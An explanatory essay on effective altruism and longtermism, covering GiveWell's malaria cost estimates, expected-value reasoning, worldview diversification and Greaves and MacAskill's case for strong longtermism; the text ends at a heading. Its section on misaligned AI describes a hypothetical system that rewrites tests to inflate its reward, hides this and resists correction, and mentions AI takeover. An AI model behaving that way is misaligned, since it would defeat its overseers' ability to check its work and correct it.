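# Longtermism in effective altruism and the case for putting misaligned AI first

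## Effective altruism, longtermism and misaligned AI explained

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to benefit others most, and acting on the answer. The term also refers to the movement based on that project, which has tens of thousands of followers in more than 70 countries, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website. They donate to charities, choose careers and found organisations based on such research. Their work ranges from buying malaria nets to campaigning against factory farming, and a growing part of it concerns the risk that humans lose control of advanced artificial intelligence. One of the main reasons for that concern is longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. People inside and outside the movement disagree about how much of the case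 for AI work depends on longtermism.

### Starting ideas

Effective altruists start from impartiality, the view that a person's wellbeing counts the same wherever that person lives. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that someone who would save a child drowning nearby has as much reason to help a person dying ten thousand miles away. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, Yascha Mounk asked MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, whether people who give to local soup kitchens should therefore stop. MacAskill replied with an example in which a child from the donor's own community is drowning in one pond and a hundred children who are strangers are drowning in another. He thinks most people would agree that the local tie gives some extra reason to help, but not enough to outweigh a hundred lives.

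The example depends on the ratio, and effective altruists think real ratios are often that large. Governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that insecticide-treated nets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average. Because charities differ so much in how much good they do with the same money, the choice of charity can matter more than the size of the gift.

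Many of the choices involve uncertainty, and the usual way to handle it is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a donor can fund either a clinic that will certainly save 10 lives or a vaccine project with a 2% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 98% chance of saving none. The project's expected value is 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 lives, which is twice the clinic's, although the project will most likely save nobody.

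Most people can accept that trade, but it becomes harder when the chance shrinks to one in a billion and the prize grows to a trillion lives, for an expected value of 1,000 lives. Fanaticism is the philosophers' term for the view that any chance of a gain, however small, is better than a certain large gain if the possible gain is large enough. One of the main points in dispute is whether the case for protecting the far future requires fanaticism.

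Effective altruism took shape in the late 2000s. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to research which charities achieve the most per dollar. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the whole movement to that pledge. The name came in 2011, when Giving What We Can and the careers charity 80,000 Hours needed a shared legal entity and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism.

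### Comparing problems

Effective altruists usually compare whole problems before they compare charities, and they apply three tests. Importance is how much good would follow from solving the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and labour already goes into it. Tractability is how far extra resources would go towards solving it. Expressed as ratios, the three multiply into the figure that a donor wants:

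good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Suppose a disease causes the loss of a million years of healthy life, the world spends $10 million on it, and 1% more spending would remove 0.1% of it. An extra $100,000 would then restore 1,000 healthy years, at $100 each. If the world were already spending $1 billion, the same $100,000 would increase spending by only 0.01% and restore 10 years, at $10,000 each. The disease is equally bad and equally responsive in both cases, but the extra money does a hundredth of the good in the second because the world already spends a hundred times as much.

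Multiplying the three factors also guards against relying on only one of them. A problem may be neglected because nobody can do anything about it, in which case its near-zero tractability brings the whole product close to zero.

*Effective altruism in depth* applies this reasoning to pandemics. The United States spends around $8 billion a year on preventing them and around $280 billion on counterterrorism, though COVID-19 killed over 21 million people and terrorists have killed about 500,000 in fifty years. According to the same introduction, a few thousand researchers are working to keep advanced AI systems in line with human values, while hundreds of thousands of people, potentially millions, are working to make the systems more powerful. These numbers show only how neglected the problem is. It is much harder to estimate the problem's importance, which depends on how likely a catastrophe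 is, and its tractability, which depends on whether those few thousand researchers can prevent one.

### Near-term effective altruism, longtermism and strong longtermism

Near-term effective altruism focuses on helping people or animals living now or soon, mostly through programmes with measured results. A donor who doubts that anyone can tell which gifts will help future people can take this approach without thinking that those people matter less.

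*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), an Oxford volume with chapters by supporters and critics, describes longtermism roughly as the view that making the distant future go better is one of today's key moral priorities. Calls for long-term thinking about climate or poverty usually concern the coming decades, perhaps a century, while longtermists think about thousands or even millions of years. Their usual argument has three premises: future people matter morally, most of the people who will ever live may well live in the future, and people alive today can predictably affect whether those lives happen and how well they go. The first premise extends impartiality about where people live to when they live. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley) states it as the claim that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens.

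Strong longtermism goes further, holding that what matters most about our present actions is their effect on the far future (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021, *The case for strong longtermism*). The far future here begins a surprisingly long time after the decision, say 100 years. Greaves and MacAskill claim that the best available benefits to the far future are many times larger than near-term benefits, which may still be large in absolute terms.

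The two views are easy to confuse, partly because the meaning of "longtermism" has changed. When MacAskill proposed the term in October 2017, he defined it as the view that long-run effects are the most important determinant of an action's value, which is close to what he now calls strong longtermism. He later used "longtermism" for the moderate view because he expected many people to find that view attractive, while even defenders of the strong view admitted that it was unintuitive. He modelled this usage on "environmentalism", since environmentalists think the environment is important without thinking that it is the only important thing.

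A foundation that accepts moderate longtermism can still spend half its money on malaria nets, but one that accepts strong longtermism has to compare the nets with other uses of the money by their effects a century or more from now.

An action's long-run effects may be impossible to judge. A child whose life is saved will go on to meet people and perhaps have children, and after a few centuries nobody could say whether the resulting changes had been good or bad overall. Having no good grounds for such a judgment is called cluelessness. Longtermists therefore look for events whose consequences are both lasting and foreseeable.

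### Existential risk

Extinction is the clearest example of an event of that kind. It is a persistent state, meaning a condition of the world that tends to last a very long time once it begins. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An example of the second type is a worldwide dictatorship with surveillance so complete that no one could ever overthrow it. Billions of people might live under it for millennia, but humanity would have lost nearly all its chances of something better. Despite its many deaths, COVID-19 was not an existential catastrophe, because the world could recover from it.

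How bad extinction would be depends partly on the value of lives that have not yet begun. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so adding happy lives improves it, and extinction would lose the value of every good life that would have followed. On person-affecting views, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Creating happy people is then not in itself a gain, and extinction is bad mainly because of what it does to those who die.

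Another dispute is about how long the danger will last. If every century carries a high risk of extinction, surviving this one extends humanity's future only a little. Many longtermists instead accept the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. Preventing a catastrophe this century would then secure a very long future.

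People can worry about existential risk without being longtermists. MacAskill gave Mounk two separate reasons for working on global catastrophes. The first is that little work goes into preventing them relative to their probability, so this work may help people alive today as much as bed nets do, though the estimate is far less certain. The second is that some catastrophes would also harm every later generation. Longtermists, in turn, need not concentrate on existential risk. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, argues that faster economic growth is among the best ways to improve the distant future.

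### Misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its designers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. It need not be malicious. Designers can train a system only on what they can specify or score, and a system can score well without doing what they want. For example, a company that wants working software might train a programming system by rewarding it for each automatic test its code passes. The system can also raise its score by rewriting the tests so that no program could fail them, which fully meets its stated target even though the software still does not work.

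A programmer who reads the code will catch this and restore the tests. The worry about advanced AI is that this remedy may not last. A system more capable than its overseers might hide what it had done, and might resist correction because correction would stop it from reaching its goal. *Effective altruism in depth* compares the worst case to that of chimpanzees, who have little say over their own future because humans are so much more capable. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems permanently take control of the future from humans. This would count as an existential catastrophe even if people survived.

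AI could also do great harm while obeying instructions. A small group might use it to seize power, or a terrorist might use it to design a pathogen. AI safety work aims to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI through technical research, policy and the training of researchers, and it often covers these dangers too. The alignment problem is the narrower problem of ensuring that AI systems keep furthering human values as their abilities equal and then exceed those of humans.

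### How AI entered the movement

Concern about AI is older than the name effective altruism. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later focused on making advanced AI safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that total utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximise the sum of wellbeing, implies maximising the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied existential risk. Towards the end of the decade, Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's readers began to mix with the donors around GiveWell and Giving What We Can. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument for concern about AI to a wide public.

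Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell and was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT launched. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the early grants felt highly speculative, and both talent and a clear strategy were scarce. In 2019, the foundation gave $250,000 to a student side project to train newcomers to the field. The first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people. The foundation's giving to technical AI safety more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, to $157 million.

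Members moved in the same direction. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had left global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks.

The collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, badly damaged the movement in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's largest donors, and he had defrauded his customers. Funding and activity fell, but the movement has since started growing again. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25% more people engaged with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025. By September 2026 the movement was prominent enough for officials in the Trump administration to attack it by name over its warnings about AI.

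### What members now put first

The 2024 EA Survey, analysed by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the latest detailed data on members' priorities. About 1,850 people rated each cause on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority. AI risks and global health and poverty tied for the highest average rating, and about 70% of respondents rated each a top or near-top priority. AI was the top priority for 35% of respondents, global health for 30%, animal welfare for 21% and biosecurity for 15%. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that only 19% gave mental health either of the top two ratings. Global health led clearly in the first survey, in 2015, and AI has risen steadily since.

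When asked how they would divide the movement's resources, respondents gave an average of about 37% to near-term causes that help humans, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to near-term causes that help animals. Highly engaged members gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human causes, while less engaged members gave 29.7% to longtermist causes and 45.8% to near-term human ones. Because its most active members lean towards longtermism, the movement can look more longtermist from outside than its membership is as a whole.

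Support for AI work and support for longtermism also overlap less than the movement's reputation suggests. Respondents were divided over whether effects on the very long-term future matter most in doing good, and average agreement fell very slightly between 2022 and 2024, while the priority given to AI rose. Some members may now favour AI work because they expect the danger within their own lifetimes, but the survey did not ask for reasons. Respondents who agreed that long-term effects matter most were still considerably more likely to rank AI highly.

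### Six positions

Some effective altruists hold that donors should fund charities whose results researchers have measured, because good intentions and plausible forecasts often fail. Strong longtermists reply that the far future could contain so many lives that effects on it outweigh everything else. Many of them, and some who accept only moderate longtermism, conclude that preventing misaligned AI should come first because such AI could determine humanity's fate within decades. Another group reaches a similar priority without appealing to distant generations, because an AI catastrophe could kill people alive today. Other longtermists would rather work on engineered pandemics, the values of future societies, the suffering of animals and digital minds, or other problems. Critics reject both longtermism and the focus on AI takeover, arguing that both rest on speculative numbers and distract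 from present injustice and harm.

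## The view that donors should fund proven charities

More than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), about seven in eight of those deaths would not happen if children there died at the same rate as children in high-income countries. Near-term effective altruists focus on deaths like these because cheap remedies already exist. A donor can pay for a medicine that researchers have tested, find out how many children took it, and estimate how many would otherwise have died. Nobody can run the same checks on a gift intended to help people a thousand years from now.

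### How $3,000 saves a life

Seasonal malaria chemoprevention is a programme in which health workers go from door to door giving young children monthly courses of antimalarial medicine during the months when malaria spreads fastest. The charity Malaria Consortium supports it in Nigeria, partly with GiveWell's money. GiveWell (2024) works through what a $3,000 gift would do there, using figures from a $6.4 million grant that it approved in 2023:

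1. Delivering one monthly course costs about $1.37, so $3,000 pays for about 2,189 courses.
2. A child needs 4.4 courses on average, because the season lasts four months in some states and five in others. The gift therefore protects 498 children under five for a full season.
3. Without the medicine, malaria would kill about 4.1 children a year in the group that benefits. This group includes older children who take no medicine, since treating the youngest reduces the spread of malaria to everyone around them.
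4. About 70% of the year's malaria deaths occur during the season, which leaves 2.9 deaths that the medicine could prevent.
5. The programme prevents 46% of those, or 1.3 deaths.
6. GiveWell expects the gift to lead other funders to move some of their own money to other programmes. After subtracting that effect, it credits the gift with saving one life.

Protecting a child from malaria for a season costs about $7. Saving a life costs hundreds of times as much because most children would have survived the season anyway. This calculation leaves out some benefits, such as the higher earnings that children may have later if they avoid malaria.

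The $3,000 figure applies to one grant, and GiveWell expects the cost of saving a life to rise over time. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives averages for the grants it directed in 2022–2024 to the four programmes it recommends most highly:

| Programme | Cost of reaching one recipient | Average cost per life saved | GiveWell's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 | Exceptionally strong |
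| Insecticide-treated nets | $6 per net | $5,500 | Exceptionally strong |
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 | Very strong |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccines | $146 per infant | $4,500 | Exceptionally strong |

### The evidence behind the estimates

GiveWell relies mainly on randomised controlled trials, in which researchers choose by lot who receives a treatment and then compare the groups. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2018) cites seven such trials as strong evidence that the medicine reduces malaria cases. The trials were too small to detect an effect on deaths from all causes, so GiveWell has to infer the number of lives saved. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) starts from a pooled analysis of trials that found 75% fewer cases. After small adjustments, and assuming that deaths fall in proportion to cases, GiveWell estimates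 that the medicine reduces malaria deaths by 79% among children who take it. The 46% in the Nigerian calculation covers a wider group, including older children who go untreated.

GiveWell cites many high-quality studies that consistently found a strong effect from nets. It bases its rating for vaccine incentives on one high-quality study of the programme itself.

The estimates still involve a good deal of guesswork. Records of causes of death are unreliable in countries with a lot of malaria, and GiveWell assumes that malaria contributes to another 0.75 deaths for every death it causes directly. It estimates a 10% to 65% chance, depending on the place, that other funders would have paid for the campaigns anyway. More worryingly, the one large study it has seen of the programme in everyday use found that cases fell by only about 25% to 55%. GiveWell does not know why this result differs from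 those of the trials. It still trusts the trials more, but it counts the study against the programme.

Errors of this size would change the cost of saving a life, but the case for the programme would still hold. If the medicine prevented 23% of seasonal deaths in Nigeria instead of 46%, the cost would double to about $6,000. That is still a tiny fraction of what governments of rich countries typically spend to save a life.

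Comparing programmes also requires moral judgments. GiveWell treats preventing the death of a child under five from malaria as 116 times as valuable as doubling one person's consumption for a year. Donors who disagree can copy GiveWell's spreadsheet and enter their own values.

### Why a high estimate may not be enough

Many near-term effective altruists doubt that the available estimates are a reason to think a speculative project will do more good than malaria medicine, though they can accept that it could. Karnofsky made the best-known version of this argument in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Suppose someone could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If they simply followed the higher estimate, they would let the child drown.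 If donors chose this way, charities would also learn to publish high estimates and keep quiet about anything that might lower them.

Karnofsky's remedy resembles the way BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, handles beers with few reviews. The site treats every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5, so a beer with three five-star reviews scores about 3.97 and one with a hundred scores about 4.88. Statisticians call this starting assumption a prior. For charities, the prior is what a donor expects a gift to achieve before seeing an estimate for that specific charity.

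Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the formula for GiveWell. It assumes that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve:

adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ P² + estimate ÷ E²) ÷ (1 ÷ P² + 1 ÷ E²)

P is the standard deviation of the prior, a measure of how widely the donor thinks charities vary. E is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. The larger E is, the less weight the estimate gets.

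Suppose a donor assumes that the values of charities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Researchers estimate the value of a malaria programme at 3, with an error of 0.5, and its adjusted value is 2.4. They estimate the value of a speculative project at 10, but with an error of 10, so its adjusted value is only about 0.1, barely above average. If the project's backers had claimed a value of 100 with an error of 100, the adjusted value would fall to about 0.01. Under this model, backers cannot make a poorly supported project look better just by claiming a larger value for it. This also blocks many arguments that depend on very small probabilities of enormous gains.

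A later version of the model led GiveWell to a practical rule of requiring charities to meet a minimum estimated cost-effectiveness and, among those that do, looking for solid evidence instead of ever higher estimates.

Longtermists reply that the result depends mostly on the prior, and that the donor had no good reason to make it so narrow. If P is 10 instead of 1, the malaria programme's adjusted value rises to about 3, but the speculative project's rises to 5, so the speculative project now ranks higher. The only change is that the donor is more open to the idea that some charities are far better than others.

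They also argue that experience counts against the narrow prior. Under a bell curve, fewer than one charity in 30,000 would be more than four standard deviations better than average. Yet vaccinations in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charities in rich ones. A donor with a narrow enough prior would have dismissed the best global health programmes as flukes too. Defenders of a sceptical prior can answer that people have often calculated that a plan would do enormous good, but few of those plans worked.

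GiveWell admitted in 2011 that a prior is hard to justify. A charity that treats children for worms might be compared with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities, and nobody knows the average effectiveness of any of these groups. Karnofsky's argument gives donors a good reason to prefer a well-tested programme to a guess, but to show that preventing an AI catastrophe is a poor use of money, a donor would also need to defend a prior sceptical enough to outweigh the case for funding that work.

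The claim that speculative estimates are noisy has better support. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that its researchers and GiveWell's assessed a sample of each other's grants. Coefficient Giving's estimates were on average 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, which mostly pay for direct health services, but about three times as high for its own grants, many of which fund policy work and research. Different researchers looked at different sets of grants, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. But all the grants were in global health and wellbeing, where researchers have far more data than they do on preventing AI catastrophes.

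### Learning from results

A funder can find out that a malaria programme is failing and stop paying for it. Malaria Consortium runs surveys after each monthly round and each season. In the most recent seasons GiveWell reviewed, the end-of-season surveys found average coverage of 92% in Burkina Faso and 78% in Nigeria. If coverage collapsed, or parasites became resistant to the medicine, a funder could move its money to nets within a year or two. A funder trying to prevent a catastrophe that may be decades away might never learn whether its grants had helped.

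GiveWell revises its funding decisions. In 2023 it gave the malaria medicine programme in Chad one more year of money as exit funding (*Malaria Consortium — SMC Renewal in Nigeria, Burkina Faso, Chad, and Togo*). In 2025 it granted $10.4 million to extend the programme to 31 more health districts, because it now estimated that the medicine was highly cost-effective there (*Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad*). Most of GiveWell's money for the medicine has gone to West Africa, and it has substantial doubts about how well the drugs work in eastern and southern Africa.

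This advantage is smaller in practice than it could be. GiveWell says it has paid less attention to checking whether its past grants for the medicine achieved what it predicted, and it considers this a weakness. How much feedback should count is also open to dispute. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported new views on the risks of advanced AI and on what makes an idea promising. In a longer document, Karnofsky (2016) said he had also changed his mind about the importance of metrics and feedback loops.

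### Farm animals and worldview diversification

A donor who wants near-term results may still have reason to pass over malaria. Karnofsky (2016) estimated in *Worldview Diversification* that campaigns to persuade companies to stop using caged hens spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen has two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life, at one cent per year. GiveWell's top charity at the time prevented the loss of a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns therefore did 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, and 100 times as much if the human year matters 100 times more. If hens do not suffer in a way that matters morally, the campaigns did no good, and better trials of malaria medicine cannot settle whether hens suffer in that way.

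Karnofsky's answer was worldview diversification, which means dividing a budget between different outlooks on how to do good. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. These can include beliefs about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) put significant money behind each worldview it found highly plausible, though not necessarily in equal shares.

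His main argument relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that in fields such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good once a funder had paid for the best opportunities. A funder might have ten equal grants to divide among ten worldviews, where one grant does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others. Giving one grant to each worldview produces 5 + 9, or 14 units, while giving all ten to the best worldview only doubles its 5 units to 10.

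By the same arithmetic, the argument fails if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others, because concentrating the money would then do more good. The hen comparison produced ratios of 100 or more. Karnofsky accepted that very large differences would outweigh diminishing returns, but he did not take the ratios literally. He thought the plausible worldviews were in roughly the same range once he allowed for everything he was unsure about.

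He also gave a reason that does not require comparing hens with children. Suppose people with different values had to agree on how to use their money before knowing which of them would be rich. They might agree that whoever became rich would fund everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person's own cause would lose perhaps half of what it could have achieved, and the other causes would gain far more. A funder that works in several fields also keeps staff who can expand its work in any of them if its views change.

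The case against diversification is that a funder trying to do the most good has no reason to avoid risk. Investors diversify because losing everything would ruin them, but a foundation does not go bankrupt when its grants achieve nothing. If one worldview might offer 10,000 times as much good as the others, even a 1% chance that it is correct could justify giving it the whole budget.

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) pointed out that fixed budgets can also waste money by every worldview's own standards. Suppose that an extra $1 million could save 300 lives or spare 1 million hens this year, and 200 lives or 3 million hens next year. Compared with keeping both budgets fixed, moving $1 million from hens to health this year and the same amount back next year would save 100 more lives and spare 2 million more hens. Sempere accepts that trades between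 the budgets could fix this, and that Open Philanthropy's actual system was probably more sophisticated than the one he criticised. He would prefer funders to estimate the relative value of different causes directly, but concedes that such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative longtermist work.

The dispute continues inside Coefficient Giving. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, thinks GiveWell's safer grants have some extra value as diversification. A colleague who wrote the December 2025 announcement with him thinks the cost-effectiveness estimates already capture the grants' benefits.

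### Funding in 2026

Donors now give far more to this kind of work than they did a few years ago. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, and it expects to approach or exceed $1 billion for all of 2026. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) gives a higher total of $427 million for 2025 because it includes gifts that donors earmarked for particular charities. GiveWell expects the programmes it funded in 2025 to save about 86,000 lives.

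The four top programmes, which have the strongest evidence, received only 29% of the $427 million, down from about three quarters the year before. The rest paid for other work, including newer programmes, policy change and research. GiveWell attributes the shift to what the top charities needed in 2025 and says it thinks no less of their programmes. It is often less certain about its other grants individually, but believes they can do more good as a group.

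In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly doubling the total it had committed to them over the previous decade. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls this a one-off surge. The foundation is giving more mainly because it expects its largest funder, Good Ventures, and others to provide much more money for global health in the coming years. It wants to fund the cheapest ways of saving lives before other donors do, and to give charities time to grow. It warns that much of the expected money depends on very volatile assets and may never arrive.

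With more to spend, both organisations have lowered the cost-effectiveness that a grant must reach. GiveWell reduced its threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, which it estimates may allow around $90 million in extra grants this year. Coefficient Giving halved its bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000 to about 1,000, so each dollar must now do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health programme, that means saving a year of healthy life for $100. Coefficient Giving's new bar equals only about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale. The weakest grants GiveWell would accept therefore still look better than the weakest Coefficient Giving would, which is one reason to send GiveWell more money.

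AI was a secondary reason for Coefficient Giving to spend faster. It thinks AI may transform the world in the coming years and that, if people manage the transition safely, the world could become far richer and need less global health aid. In that case, a dollar spent on malaria medicine now would do more good than one spent later. Coefficient Giving is also rapidly expanding its work on making the transition safe.

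## The view that effects on the far future matter most

A donor who buys malaria nets can expect to save a child's life for a few thousand dollars. Strong longtermists do not dispute that estimate. They argue that other uses of the money do much more good once the calculation includes everyone who may ever live. Their argument has five steps:

1. Wellbeing matters equally whenever people live.
2. The expected number of future people is vast.
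3. People today can improve the far future in ways they can foresee.
4. The best ways of doing so bring many times more expected benefit per dollar than the best near-term programmes.
5. When so much is at stake and acting costs comparatively little, people ought to choose one of the best options.

The moderate longtermism in MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* depends on only the first three steps, which he does not consider particularly controversial. The fourth step leads to strong longtermism, and the fifth moves from a claim about what is valuable to a claim about what we ought to do.

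The first step is that wellbeing doesn't matter less merely because it comes later, and the argument hardly works without it. If a year of good life lost 1% of its value for every year of delay, a steady population that lasted forever would count for only as much as the same population living for about 100 years with no discounting. Greaves and MacAskill report that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that their paper cites, 38% rejected it.

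### Bostrom on speed and safety

Bostrom (2003) began *Astronomical Waste* with resources that nobody is using. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Every century of delay in settling it would mean the loss of about 10²³ possible lives, or more than ten trillion per second. If computers powered by the stars could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

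Bostrom concluded from this that developing technology safely matters far more than developing it quickly, although the argument may seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could hasten or delay settlement by only years or decades. If a settled civilisation would flourish for a billion years, raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point adds ten million expected years of flourishing, while a ten-year delay loses only ten. Bostrom therefore thought that utilitarians could replace the instruction to maximise expected wellbeing with the simpler "Minimize existential risk!"

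Bostrom later called a version of this rule "maxipok" and defended it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), arguing that many theories of value, not only utilitarianism, give enormous weight to small reductions in existential risk. Under maxipok, people who want to do good impartially should try to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. The rule is narrower than strong longtermism. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects maxipok, arguing that even if strong longtermism is true, many other ways of improving the future may do as much good as reducing existential risk.

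According to Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Nick Beckstead made the broader claim in his 2013 doctoral thesis that what matters most is doing what is best for the general course of our descendants' development over millions, billions or trillions of years. That course could improve even if the chance of survival stayed the same.

Greaves and MacAskill wanted to show that a similar conclusion follows from a much wider range of moral and factual beliefs. They published their argument as a working paper in 2021, and Greaves and colleagues later included a version in *Essays on Longtermism*. The working paper gives figures for the size of the future and the cost of protecting it.

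### How many people may live in the future

Humans have existed for over 200,000 years. From that record, researchers estimate that humanity can expect to last at least another 87,000 years if it faces only natural dangers. Mammal species typically survive for between half a million and six million years. Humans might last much longer, because they have technology and live all over the planet, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. But technology also creates dangers that no other mammal has faced, so humans might die out sooner.

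The possible number of future lives also depends on where people live and whether computers can have conscious minds. Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry, who combined his best guess at how long civilisation would last with a conservative estimate of how many lives each setting could support.

| Scenario | What it requires | Duration | Lives per century | Total future lives |
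|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species | 1 million years | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital life | Computers can also have conscious minds | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | People settle beyond Earth but stay near the Sun | 10 billion years | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital life | Conscious digital minds live around the Sun | 1 billion years | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
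| Milky Way | People settle planets around other stars | 10 trillion years | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital life | Conscious digital minds spread across the galaxy | 10 trillion years | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Settling the Solar System would give people access to over two billion times as much solar energy as they have now. The Milky Way probably contains well over 250 million rocky planets at a suitable distance from their stars, and some stars should shine for trillions of years. Digital minds would further raise the number of possible future lives because they could live in more kinds of places and might need less energy each.

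Nobody knows how likely these scenarios are, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that the expected number of future people is vast on almost any reasonable set of probabilities. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives by itself, and the total only halves if there is a 50% chance that humanity is about to die out. They conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion.

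Nearly all of that number comes from the scenarios that are hardest to check. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this worry, so they also test their argument on two smaller estimates. Their low estimate is 10¹⁸, which a one-in-a-billion chance of the biological Solar System scenario would be enough to produce. Their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, is for a future in which people never leave Earth and digital minds never exist.

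Even the restricted estimate allows for a long future. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper reaches the same figure from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years with at least ten billion lives per century. More pessimistic estimates are possible. People in rich societies have fewer children, and some writers think the world's population could start to shrink around 2100 and keep shrinking indefinitely.

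### Changes that last

A vast future gives people no reason to act differently if they cannot affect it, and the effects of most actions seem to fade. Suppose a reform saves 100 lives in its first decade, and the number halves each decade after that. The reform will save about 200 lives in total, whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney describes a related objection that the far future may be so hard to predict that near-term effects still determine which actions have the most expected value.

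Greaves and MacAskill answer that persistent states are an exception, because they last so long once they begin. They look for cases in which the world might soon settle into one of several persistent states, some much better than others, and in which people can change the probabilities. Put simply, the benefit of such an action is

expected benefit = change in probability × difference in value per century × expected number of centuries

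A reform certain to save 100 lives in every decade for a million years would save ten million lives, compared with about 200 for the one that fades.

Extinction is the clearest persistent state because humans would almost certainly never evolve again. Survival is also persistent, but less reliably so, because people who survive one catastrophe may die in a later one. The number of centuries in the formula therefore depends partly on whether the time of perils hypothesis is true.

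A dictatorship or an AI system that nobody could ever remove would also be a persistent state. Showing that such a regime would last takes more argument, since no government so far has been permanent. Greaves and MacAskill include these cases partly so that their argument depends less on rejecting person-affecting views, because vast numbers of people might still exist under a permanent regime, and their lives could go well or badly.

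People may also fail to see which actions would help. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, because they could not foresee how much good science would do. People today may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a choice can be reasonable given what people know, even if later discoveries would have changed it. They also think it is too pessimistic to assume that attempts to prevent a catastrophe are as likely to backfire as to succeed. Their reply is most convincing for dangers like asteroids, where people understand both the danger and the remedy well.

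### The asteroid calculation

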